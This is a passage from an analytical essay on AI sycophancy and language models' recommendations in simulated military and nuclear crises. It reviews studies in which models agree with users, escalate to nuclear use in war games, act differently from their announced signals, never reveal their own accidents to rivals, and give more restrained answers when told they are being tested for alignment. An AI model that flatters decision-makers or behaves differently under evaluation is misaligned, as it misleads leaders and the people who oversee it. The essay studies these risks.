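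The percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side. The typical model clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 of its replies to 3,027 advice requests. When the models did take a side, they usually took the user's. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways. The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts results from how the researchers chose the posts. The models are also old. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report testing models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025.

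The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict in their lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite.

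On a seven-point scale, people who received approval rated themselves about 2 points more "in the right" in one imagined dispute, about 1.5 points more in the other, and about 1 point more in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by about half a point in the real disputes. Yet they rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

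These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. Being in the right is also different from being likely to win. An exploratory analysis is more directly relevant to war. It found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Advice on an invasion that neglected the enemy in the same way would leave out their likely response, which is often what turns a short war into a long one.

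### Whether agreement makes people more certain

Steve Rathje and colleagues measured certainty directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that the researchers had set up either to agree with them or to challenge them. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence, a bias called overplacement.

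Rathje and colleagues traced the rise in certainty to the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If the same is true of military advice, removing the compliments would do little good, because the minister with his 12 accurate reports received none. Cheng's team likewise found that a more neutral tone did not weaken the effect on people's judgement. Participants in Rathje's experiments saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased.

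One-sided evidence can increase confidence even on a question with a definite answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. Suppose the series is 2, 4, 6, the rule is "any rising numbers", and a player guesses "numbers that go up by two". If an assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, the example is correct but fits both rules, so it can't reveal the player's mistake. An example such as 3, 11, 40 would reveal it, because it fits only the actual rule.

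Among 105 people who played with an ordinary GPT model that had not been told to be agreeable, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. This rise was small compared with the differences between individuals, whose changes had a standard deviation of 22.7 points. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often. The GPT group's failure to find the rule is the more serious result, because most of the group were still wrong while their average confidence rose slightly.

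In theory, even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false by talking to an agreeable chatbot. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of this by Kartik Chandra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each set of conditions, and a chatbot that always agreed misled half of the simulated users, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. Some risk remained when the chatbot could state only true facts, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic.

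Most of the experiments on people lasted minutes, but governments may spend months preparing for a war. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that repeated praise from AI leads people to overlook possible difficulties, but it is theoretical and did not measure this. None of these experiments used officials or asked about a war. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study gave algorithms less weight than the public did. Such professionals may also be better at resisting a chatbot's agreement, though people are generally less suspicious of advice they like.

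### Why agreement misleads

Suppose a leader is 60% sure that a war would be over within a month. He consults an adviser that he believes is independent and right 80% of the time, and the adviser agrees with him. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, he should now be about 86% sure:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86

The calculation is correct for the adviser he thinks he has. But an adviser that always agrees would have said yes whether the war was going to be short or long, so both 0.8 and 0.2 become 1. Its answer contains no information about the war's length, so his confidence should have stayed at 0.6 instead of rising by 26 points.

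Most real systems would fall somewhere in between. The middle row of this table describes an adviser that agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer, which is right 80% of the time.

| Adviser | How often it agrees | How sure the leader should be after a yes | How sure he is if he trusts it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 56% | 86% | 86% |
| Agrees automatically half the time | 78% | 69% | 86% |
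| Always agrees | 100% | 60% | 86% |

When the partly sycophantic adviser says no, the leader should lower his estimate to 27%, just as he should if an honest adviser said no. But he would hear no from it only 22% of the time, compared with 44% from an honest adviser. A leader with such a system should therefore pay close attention whenever it disagrees with him, even though people tend to discount unwelcome advice.

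Repetition makes the problem worse. If he treats a second yes as new evidence, he becomes 96% sure, and a third makes him 99% sure. This could easily happen if three departments asked the same model the same leading question and each sent him the answer under its own name.

Misjudging how long a war will last can be enough to prevent a settlement. In the earlier example, A overrated its chance of winning by 0.15, B overrated its own by 0.10, and each expected a war to cost it 0.10. Suppose instead that A expects to lose 0.05 in a short war and 0.40 in a long one. If A's leader is 60% sure the war will be short, he expects an average cost of 0.19. He will accept any share above 0.46, and B will concede up to 0.50, so they can settle. If the adviser's agreement makes him 86% sure, his expected cost falls to about 0.10 and he demands at least 0.55, which is more than B will concede. The adviser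 can prevent a settlement in this way even if it has no information about the war and never mentions who would win.

Knowing about sycophancy only partly protects a leader from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) study a theoretical AI that is better informed than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. It tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who don't expect this mistake the tilt for information. Users who do expect it can correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

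The distortion in this model is worst when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict. This is a concern for decisions on war, because the advice would most mislead a leader who wants to attack but suspects it would go badly, and who might otherwise hold back. A leader who wants to attack and is sure of success would probably do so whatever the advice.

### The warnings about war

Several writers apply these concerns to governments. In the TIME article *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." The experiments by Cheng's team give this some support. In one experiment with imagined disputes, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. Participants in the team's studies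 also often described sycophantic replies as fair or honest.

The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, made a similar case in June 2026, as reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). It argued that training on human feedback leads models to reinforce users' prejudices, confirm choices they have already made and ignore alternatives. The newspaper expected this to make tactical and strategic miscalculation more likely as the military uses generative AI for intelligence assessment, command and war games. It gave no evidence that such a miscalculation had occurred. Still, the warning suggests that Western critics of military AI aren't the only people with this worry, and officers who have read it may be less easily swayed by models that agree with them.

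In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that during a nuclear crisis, AI could persuade leaders that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they really are. He also argues that as AI makes fewer routine errors, it will become better at misleading people convincingly. In the example, leaders would have good reason to treat a more reliable system's answers as 80% or 90% reliable, so each answer that echoed their own views would do more damage.

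The retired Indian naval officer Srivatsan (2026) describes a related problem in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*. Planners build assumptions into a system, for instance that an adversary's past behaviour predicts its next move, and the system learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions. It can still generate unlikely scenarios, but it marks them as low in confidence and they end up in an annex that the commander never reads. Commanders accept whatever fits existing doctrine because only departures from it require a justification. Each round makes the assumptions harder to question. Srivatsan adds that sycophancy amplifies this process, since the model also learns what the commander prefers.

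Repeating doctrine and agreeing with the user are different faults, and a simple test can separate them. If one officer tells the model that the enemy will not dare to close a strait and another tells it that the enemy will, a sycophantic model agrees with both officers, while a model that has absorbed the navy's doctrine gives both the same wrong answer. Neutral wording would help with sycophancy but not with absorbed doctrine, which needs different data or a second model built on other assumptions. Srivatsan's account of how doctrine gets into the models is plausible, but his evidence that it happened comes from his reading of the 2026 Iran war, and he infers the systems' low-confidence warnings from how the war went.

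### Human flatterers and artificial ones

Human advisers flattered leaders long before computers existed. Robert Axelrod and Scott Page, game theorists at the University of Michigan, have shown that an adviser may back a bad plan out of self-interest, even if the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) explains that, for this to happen, the plan must usually turn out well but be harmful on average because its failures do so much damage.

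Suppose a war has an 80% chance of a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of a disastrous loss of 100. On average it loses 12, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. An adviser gains one point of favour if his advice turns out well and loses one if it turns out badly, so he can expect to gain 0.6 points by supporting the war and lose 0.6 by opposing it. An ambitious adviser will therefore support a war he knows is a bad bet, because four times out of five he will look wise afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, a single outcome reveals so little about the risk of catastrophe that a leader may be unable to tell such an adviser from a good one.

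Axelrod thinks the presidents of Russia and the United States have both rewarded agreement and punished dissent, and that this probably contributed to their optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran. The mathematics can't confirm this judgement.

Advisers may agree with a leader to protect their careers, and training a language model to win raters' approval can have a similar effect. One of the usual remedies, recommended by Axelrod and Page, is to judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their advice rather than by results, and to build a culture in which they are honest. A president can try this with a cabinet, but other people have finished rewarding a model before he uses it, so he has to change the model or the way he uses it.

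The comparison also shows a problem that would remain even if developers eliminated sycophancy. If a leader asks whether the war in the example will succeed, a perfectly honest model should answer that it probably will. The leader may take that as a recommendation, and the 20% chance of disaster may never come up unless somebody asks how bad failure would be.

Cheng's team told some participants that an agreeable reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. Participants said they trusted the human more, but the reply changed their judgement about equally in both cases. The experiment did not directly test whether flattery from AI is more persuasive because a machine has no obvious motive, but it suggests that one agreeable answer from AI is no more dangerous than one from a human adviser.

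AI makes agreement easier to get. A president can consult a model alone, as often as he likes, with no one like Cyrus Vance there to object. TechTarget makes a similar point about company executives, who turn to a chatbot to escape subordinates who tell them what they want to hear, but then sway its answers by how they frame their questions. Copies of one model also share the same tendency to agree, so they are less likely than a cabinet of flatterers to include someone who disagrees.

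A model's tendency to agree is in one respect easier to manage than a courtier's. Courtiers have studied their leader for years and know what he hopes to hear, but a model can infer this only from the prompt, its files and any record of earlier conversations. An aide can put the question without mentioning the leader's opinion. A government can also run a test that no president could run on his ministers, by asking a model the same question a thousand times, half with a hawkish opinion attached and half with a dovish one, and counting how often the answer changes.

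### Whether developers and users can reduce it

All 11 systems in the *Science* study were sycophantic, but to varying extents. When reporters asked about the results, OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a fixed share of answers must be sycophantic, but the 11 systems included GPT-5, which OpenAI released with changes meant to make it less so. A government would need to test the model it plans to use, on the kind of question it plans to ask.

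Cheng told O'Brien that fully fixing sycophancy might require companies to retrain their models with different preferences. It would be simpler to instruct a chatbot to challenge its users more, for example by starting a reply with "Wait a minute." Companies that sell to the public have little commercial reason to do either, because people prefer the agreeable version. A defence ministry could insist on accuracy. But the officials who try out a new system are users too, and if the ministry buys the one they like best, it may well buy the most sycophantic. It would do better to score each system's forecasts and use the results to choose between them.

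Developers could also overcorrect and build a model that objects to every plan. Its objections would provide as little information as constant approval, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. The aim is a model whose answer depends on the evidence and doesn't change with the user's opinion.

Finally, a leader can ask for the opposing case, and a language model will readily write one. This can bring up facts he had not considered, such as the 28 reports of high morale. It doesn't show which side is right, because the model would have argued just as fluently for the invasion if he had asked. A leader who is 86% sure of a short war may also see no reason to ask for the opposing case.

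## What language models recommend in simulated crises

A language model's advice could lean towards force even if a defence ministry left the minister's opinion out of every question. The bias could come from the model's initial training texts, its later training, or the way the ministry describes the crisis. To look for it, researchers give models invented crises in which no user states an opinion for them to agree with, and record what the models choose.

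Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test. Eight copies of the same model each led a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with the scenario.

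### A nuclear crisis played by three models

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities, then predicted its rival's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. It then chose a signal declaring what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

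The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models the scores. A limited nuclear strike scored 450. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
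| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average error in predicting the rival's action | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |
| Average bias in those predictions | Rival 6 points too aggressive | Rival 55 points too aggressive | Rival 43 points too restrained |

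At least one side reached 450 in 95% of games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne calls the level behind the 95% figure tactical nuclear use, but it also includes two actions that only threaten a strategic strike. The models also chose such actions on few turns. Out of about 650 choices in total, Payne lists 28 at 450 or above, not counting those made on the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11%.

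GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made the model restrained, but only until defeat looked certain. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the player's government faced destruction, and in another, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

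The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory almost automatically. The scenario about an imminent attack stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and the victory rules ignored civilian deaths. Payne's game had only a winner and a loser, whereas both sides can gain from a settlement in Fearon's bargaining model. The models' refusal to concede in this game is poor evidence of what they would advise when a concession could prevent a destructive war.

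Still, the rules didn't require escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated as far as a threat to destroy cities.

Payne also describes the gaps between signals and actions as deception. Claude's actions usually matched its signals at low levels, but at higher levels it often did more than it had announced. But rivals saw each signal only on the following turn, so it couldn't mislead them about the move made on the same turn. At most, signals could build a reputation for the model to exploit later.

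### How well the models judged their rivals and themselves

Claude's predictions came within 50 points of its rival's action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. That is a wide margin, because every action from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war scored between 3 and 100. A model that predicted a protest when its rival was about to send troops over the border would have been within 50 points.

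The serious errors came when models expected too much restraint from their opponents. Those predictions were too low by an average of 135 to 179 points, depending on the model. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. It wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but predicted another threat and lost to a full nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which the accident rule turned into an attack, so Gemini was right to expect a threat. Payne nevertheless presents this as a failure to act on a danger the model had recognised.

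Payne asked the models to rate their own forecasting ability, but the paper mostly quotes their self-assessments. It doesn't report whether high-confidence predictions came true more often than low-confidence ones, so it is unclear how well the models judged their own predictions. In one turn, Claude wrote that its analytical approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics" and then threatened its rival's cities. Leaders shouldn't assume that an AI's recommendation takes into account the doubts listed in its assessment.

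The models also treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, one of the biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list. Since no more than 15% of nuclear-level actions were supposed to go wrong, assuming intent was often reasonable. More worryingly, no model ever told its rival about its own accidents, although the prompts raised the possibility.

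### The same model under different rules

Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended one of five options to a named country: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

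In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) built a game in which a nuclear strike is always the winning move. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the final round of a contest with Beta over a resource. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians.

| Test | GPT-5.2's role | What the rules reward | How often it went nuclear |
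|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a named country | Nothing, as the test has no score or winner | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | National leader | Escalating further than the rival | Reached 450 or more in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | National leader | The same, and being ahead at the deadline | Reached 450 or more in 8 of 8 games |
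| Touchent, in English | Adviser whose leaders expect to win | A strike with no retaliation | Recommended a launch in 90 of 90 answers |

Payne's rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when it answers a single question. But Jensen's and Touchent's tests both count single answers, and the same model almost never recommended a nuclear strike in one and always did in the other. The set-up clearly matters a great deal. So does the choice of model, because Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in Touchent's English prompts unless Alpha was losing.

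By contrast, in Payne's earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing a dispute between states could negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. Like people, they took more risk when the prompt described the situation in terms of losses, but usually by matching the other side's move.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and were much more common than nuclear use. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is hard to say whether these rates are high. A threat can also lead to war if the other side doesn't believe it and the leader who made it feels unable to back down.

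### Asking again, or asking differently

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different advice. In the benchmark, a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

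An official who asks a model once sees only one of its possible answers, and that answer looks firmer than it is. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five offices each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one receives that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). An adviser who wants that recommendation can keep asking until the model gives it.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of the recommendations to North Korea, 20% of those to Pakistan and about 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Even so, two rivals that used the same model in the same situation could get different advice solely because of their identities. Adding sentences about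 a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, clearly raising the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Touchent found that language had a much larger effect. When Alpha was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of its English answers and none of its Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% and 17%. When Alpha was losing badly, language made little difference to the model's recommendations.

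To test whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more, Touchent kept the question in English and told the model to write all its analysis in Japanese. The model recommended a launch 37% of the time, compared with 93% when told to write its analysis in English. But when given the same English question with no instruction about language, it recommended a launch only 40% of the time. Telling it to write its analysis in English had therefore more than doubled the rate, even though the instruction didn't mention war or winning. Each condition had only 30 answers, so the percentages are rough, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

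Reasoning in Japanese is not a general remedy. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most answers whatever the language.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its advice. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. Each prompt gave low or high forecasts for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. The models rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, and the average was 21. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the overall average fell to 7, and every model gave lower ratings on average.

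A ministry that tells a model that it is running a safety test may therefore see more restraint in the test than it will get later. The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included.

In the ordinary prompts, the chance of success was an important factor in the models' recommendations, which matters when leaders overestimate their chances. The models took the forecast as given. If officials enter a high chance of success when the true chance is low, a model that responds this way will be more likely to recommend war, even if it has no bias towards force or towards pleasing anyone. The recommendation may then look like independent support for the officials' forecast, although it is based on that forecast.

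### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Any user can make some changes that reduce escalation considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tested each change in ten games and scored actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attack.

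Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the average score by 48%. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. A more neutral instruction to balance its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction cut it by 28%. A short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%, so telling the model to think about the problem worked better than giving it facts.

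Elbaum and Panter's results don't support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model give its most likely answer more often, so a model that recommends an attack 60% of the time at the normal setting could recommend one nearly every time at a lower setting. And if adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt can make a model more peaceful, an official who wants a war can probably find a similarly short addition that makes it more aggressive.

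### Why nobody knows where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly keep their doubts private. This would fit the benchmark's finding that models recommend nuclear threats far more readily than nuclear use. But the training texts can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 recommended almost no strikes in one test and only strikes in another, having learned from the same texts.

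League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that models escalate because of the goals that games give them. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they had models play two nuclear states with an old border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

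They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so it is still unknown which difference explains why their first games stayed peaceful. To find out, they propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goals and the menu separately. Repeating the existing tests won't identify the cause, because more runs of a biased model will mostly measure the same bias more precisely.

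If League and Dawson are right, that isn't especially reassuring, because governments seldom ask for advice without a goal. A president who asks how to reopen a strait or destroy a missile programme gives the model an objective much like the one that set off the nuclear exchange in their game.

In a set of Napoleonic war games run with language models, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation. A model that did this in a real crisis would give advice suited to an earlier one.

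### From playing a leader to advising one

Most of these tests ask a model to make a decision, while a real leader would more often ask it for options, likely reactions and risks. Role-play can also create some of the behaviour that researchers then attribute to the model. For example, Payne calls Gemini a "madman", and Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. It wrote some of these remarks while playing one of the two leaders, whom Payne's instructions described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. This is evidence of real differences between the models, but it doesn't show that the same styles would appear in a briefing paper.

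Jensen's and Touchent's tests come closer to advice, but they make the model choose from a fixed list. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the list on a sample of questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Their alternatives often combined the listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A human adviser might well do the same.

There is much less evidence about how such advice affects the people who receive it. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which a human team playing China faced two American security councils, one human and one AI. The AI council signalled that it aimed to minimise confrontation, and the China team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. The same team backed down against the human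 council, which seemed more willing to fight.

This is one comparison, and the institute cautions that Americans were playing China, but it still shows why low escalation scores do not prove that advice is safe. A cautious adviser may keep its own side from starting a war, but it may also encourage an opponent to start one. GPT-5.2's restraint likewise encouraged opponents to attack in Payne's games without deadlines.

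The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise the institute ran in November 2025, in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI-run Russia in an imagined Arctic crisis. The exercise tested whether AI could play a believable opponent. The institute did not set out to evaluate the attachés' decisions, so the exercise doesn't show whether AI advice would have changed them.

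*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. But a quick summary could also give a leader more time to think. The Israeli targeting experiment is still the closest measurement of human choices. Its results point towards less force, but the personnel were judging single strikes, not whether to start a war.

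A direct test would put teams of officials in the same simulated crisis and randomly assign each team a hawkish AI adviser, a cautious one or none. The researchers would need to record each team's plan before it saw any advice. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the advice had led a team to attack or only matched what the team had already decided.

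## How agencies use AI assessments in arguments over war

Officials in a simulated crisis have little at stake beyond the exercise. In a real government, the air force may favour a bombing campaign that the foreign ministry opposes, and an official assessment that the bombing would work helps the air force win the argument. The assessment can also provide political cover, or protection from blame. If the campaign fails, the minister who approved it can say that he followed the best analysis available, even if the assessment had no influence on his decision.

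Officials can have reasons for wanting a favourable assessment that are unrelated to its accuracy. During the Vietnam War, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) often criticised the results of American bombing but occasionally issued a more hopeful evaluation. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, brought one of the hopeful evaluations directly to President Lyndon Johnson's attention. Richard Betts gives this example in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which argues that major intelligence failures are mainly due to leaders' psychology rather than analysts missing the relevant facts. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes Betts's view that the people who use intelligence make the worst mistakes more often than those who collect or analyse it.

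If Betts is right, a more accurate forecast will prevent fewer bad wars than its accuracy suggests. He also doubted the usual remedy of giving a leader several competing advocates, because giving them equal standing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who isn't an expert has trouble deciding between experts who disagree. A good record in earlier disputes doesn't prove that an adviser is right in the current one. In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, challenged his intelligence officers by warning of an attack that did not come. He was right in October, but by then he had lost the credibility to persuade his colleagues.

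### Why officials under attack turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation when others distrust their judgement. His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, electricity companies and rival federal agencies attacked its projects, and the Corps responded with stricter rules for adding up costs and benefits. French state engineers had more prestige and fewer powerful critics, so they could rely more on their own judgement.

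A president whose legislature is sceptical about a war would find it much more useful to say that the analysis gives a 68% chance of success than to say that he expects to win. If the legislature and his generals all supported the war, he might not need a forecast of victory.

Joshua Rovner reached a similar conclusion about secret intelligence in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He asked why leaders sometimes politicise intelligence, or have it shaped to suit a policy, when they could ignore what they dislike. He found that they do so when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and face opponents at home who could stop it. An intelligence agency's support is then valuable because the agency has access to secrets and appears to have no political stake.

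### Iraq in 2003

The American decision to invade Iraq fits Rovner's account well. On 26 August 2002, before the intelligence agencies had written a joint estimate on the question, Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that there was no doubt Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Senators asked for an estimate in September, and the agencies produced it in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted to authorise force. It stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Energy Department experts disputed a main piece of evidence for it, aluminium tubes that other agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The public version dropped many of the qualifications and did not name the agencies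 that disagreed.

Scholars still disagree about how much political pressure mattered. The American Interest (2007), reviewing a later book by Betts, reports his view that the estimate failed more because of poor collection than poor analysis, and was "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available." Robert Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed the estimate for the government, thought that analysts would have reached similar conclusions without pressure. Rovner gives pressure a larger role, especially in making the estimates more certain. These views are partly compatible, because analysts can honestly reach a wrong conclusion from poor evidence, and politicians who like it can then make it sound more certain than the analysts did.

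A small group in the Pentagon's policy office wrote its own assessment of the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, found stronger links than the intelligence agencies had, and presented its findings to senior officials. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called the group's actions inappropriate, though not illegal.

Unwelcome assessments received much less attention. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council warned that Iraq was deeply divided and that its groups might fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it. The warning was far more accurate than the estimate on weapons, but it had little effect on planning. James Wirtz, who worked with Jervis on his review, told Defense Media Network that policymakers often dismiss an estimate as harebrained when it conflicts with their expectations.

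Officials also used the weapons estimate as political cover. After inspectors found no stockpiles, those who had argued for the war said the intelligence had been wrong. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that the CIA's director, George Tenet, had called the case a "slam dunk" at a White House meeting in December 2002. Tenet later complained that the administration had used the remark to shift the blame to him, although it had effectively decided on war before the meeting.

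### Shopping for a forecast

In 2002, an official who wanted a second opinion needed staff, weeks of work and a group that investigators could later discover. With a language model, one aide can get another assessment in minutes. Because the model's answers vary, the aide can keep asking and report only the answer he likes.

Suppose a model's forecasts of the chance of victory average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each run is independent. As the number of runs grows, the highest forecast rises further above 50%, even though the average of all the runs gets closer to 50%.

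| Number of runs | Highest forecast, on average | Typical error of the average of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 points |
| 5 | 62% | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 69% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 75% | 1 point |

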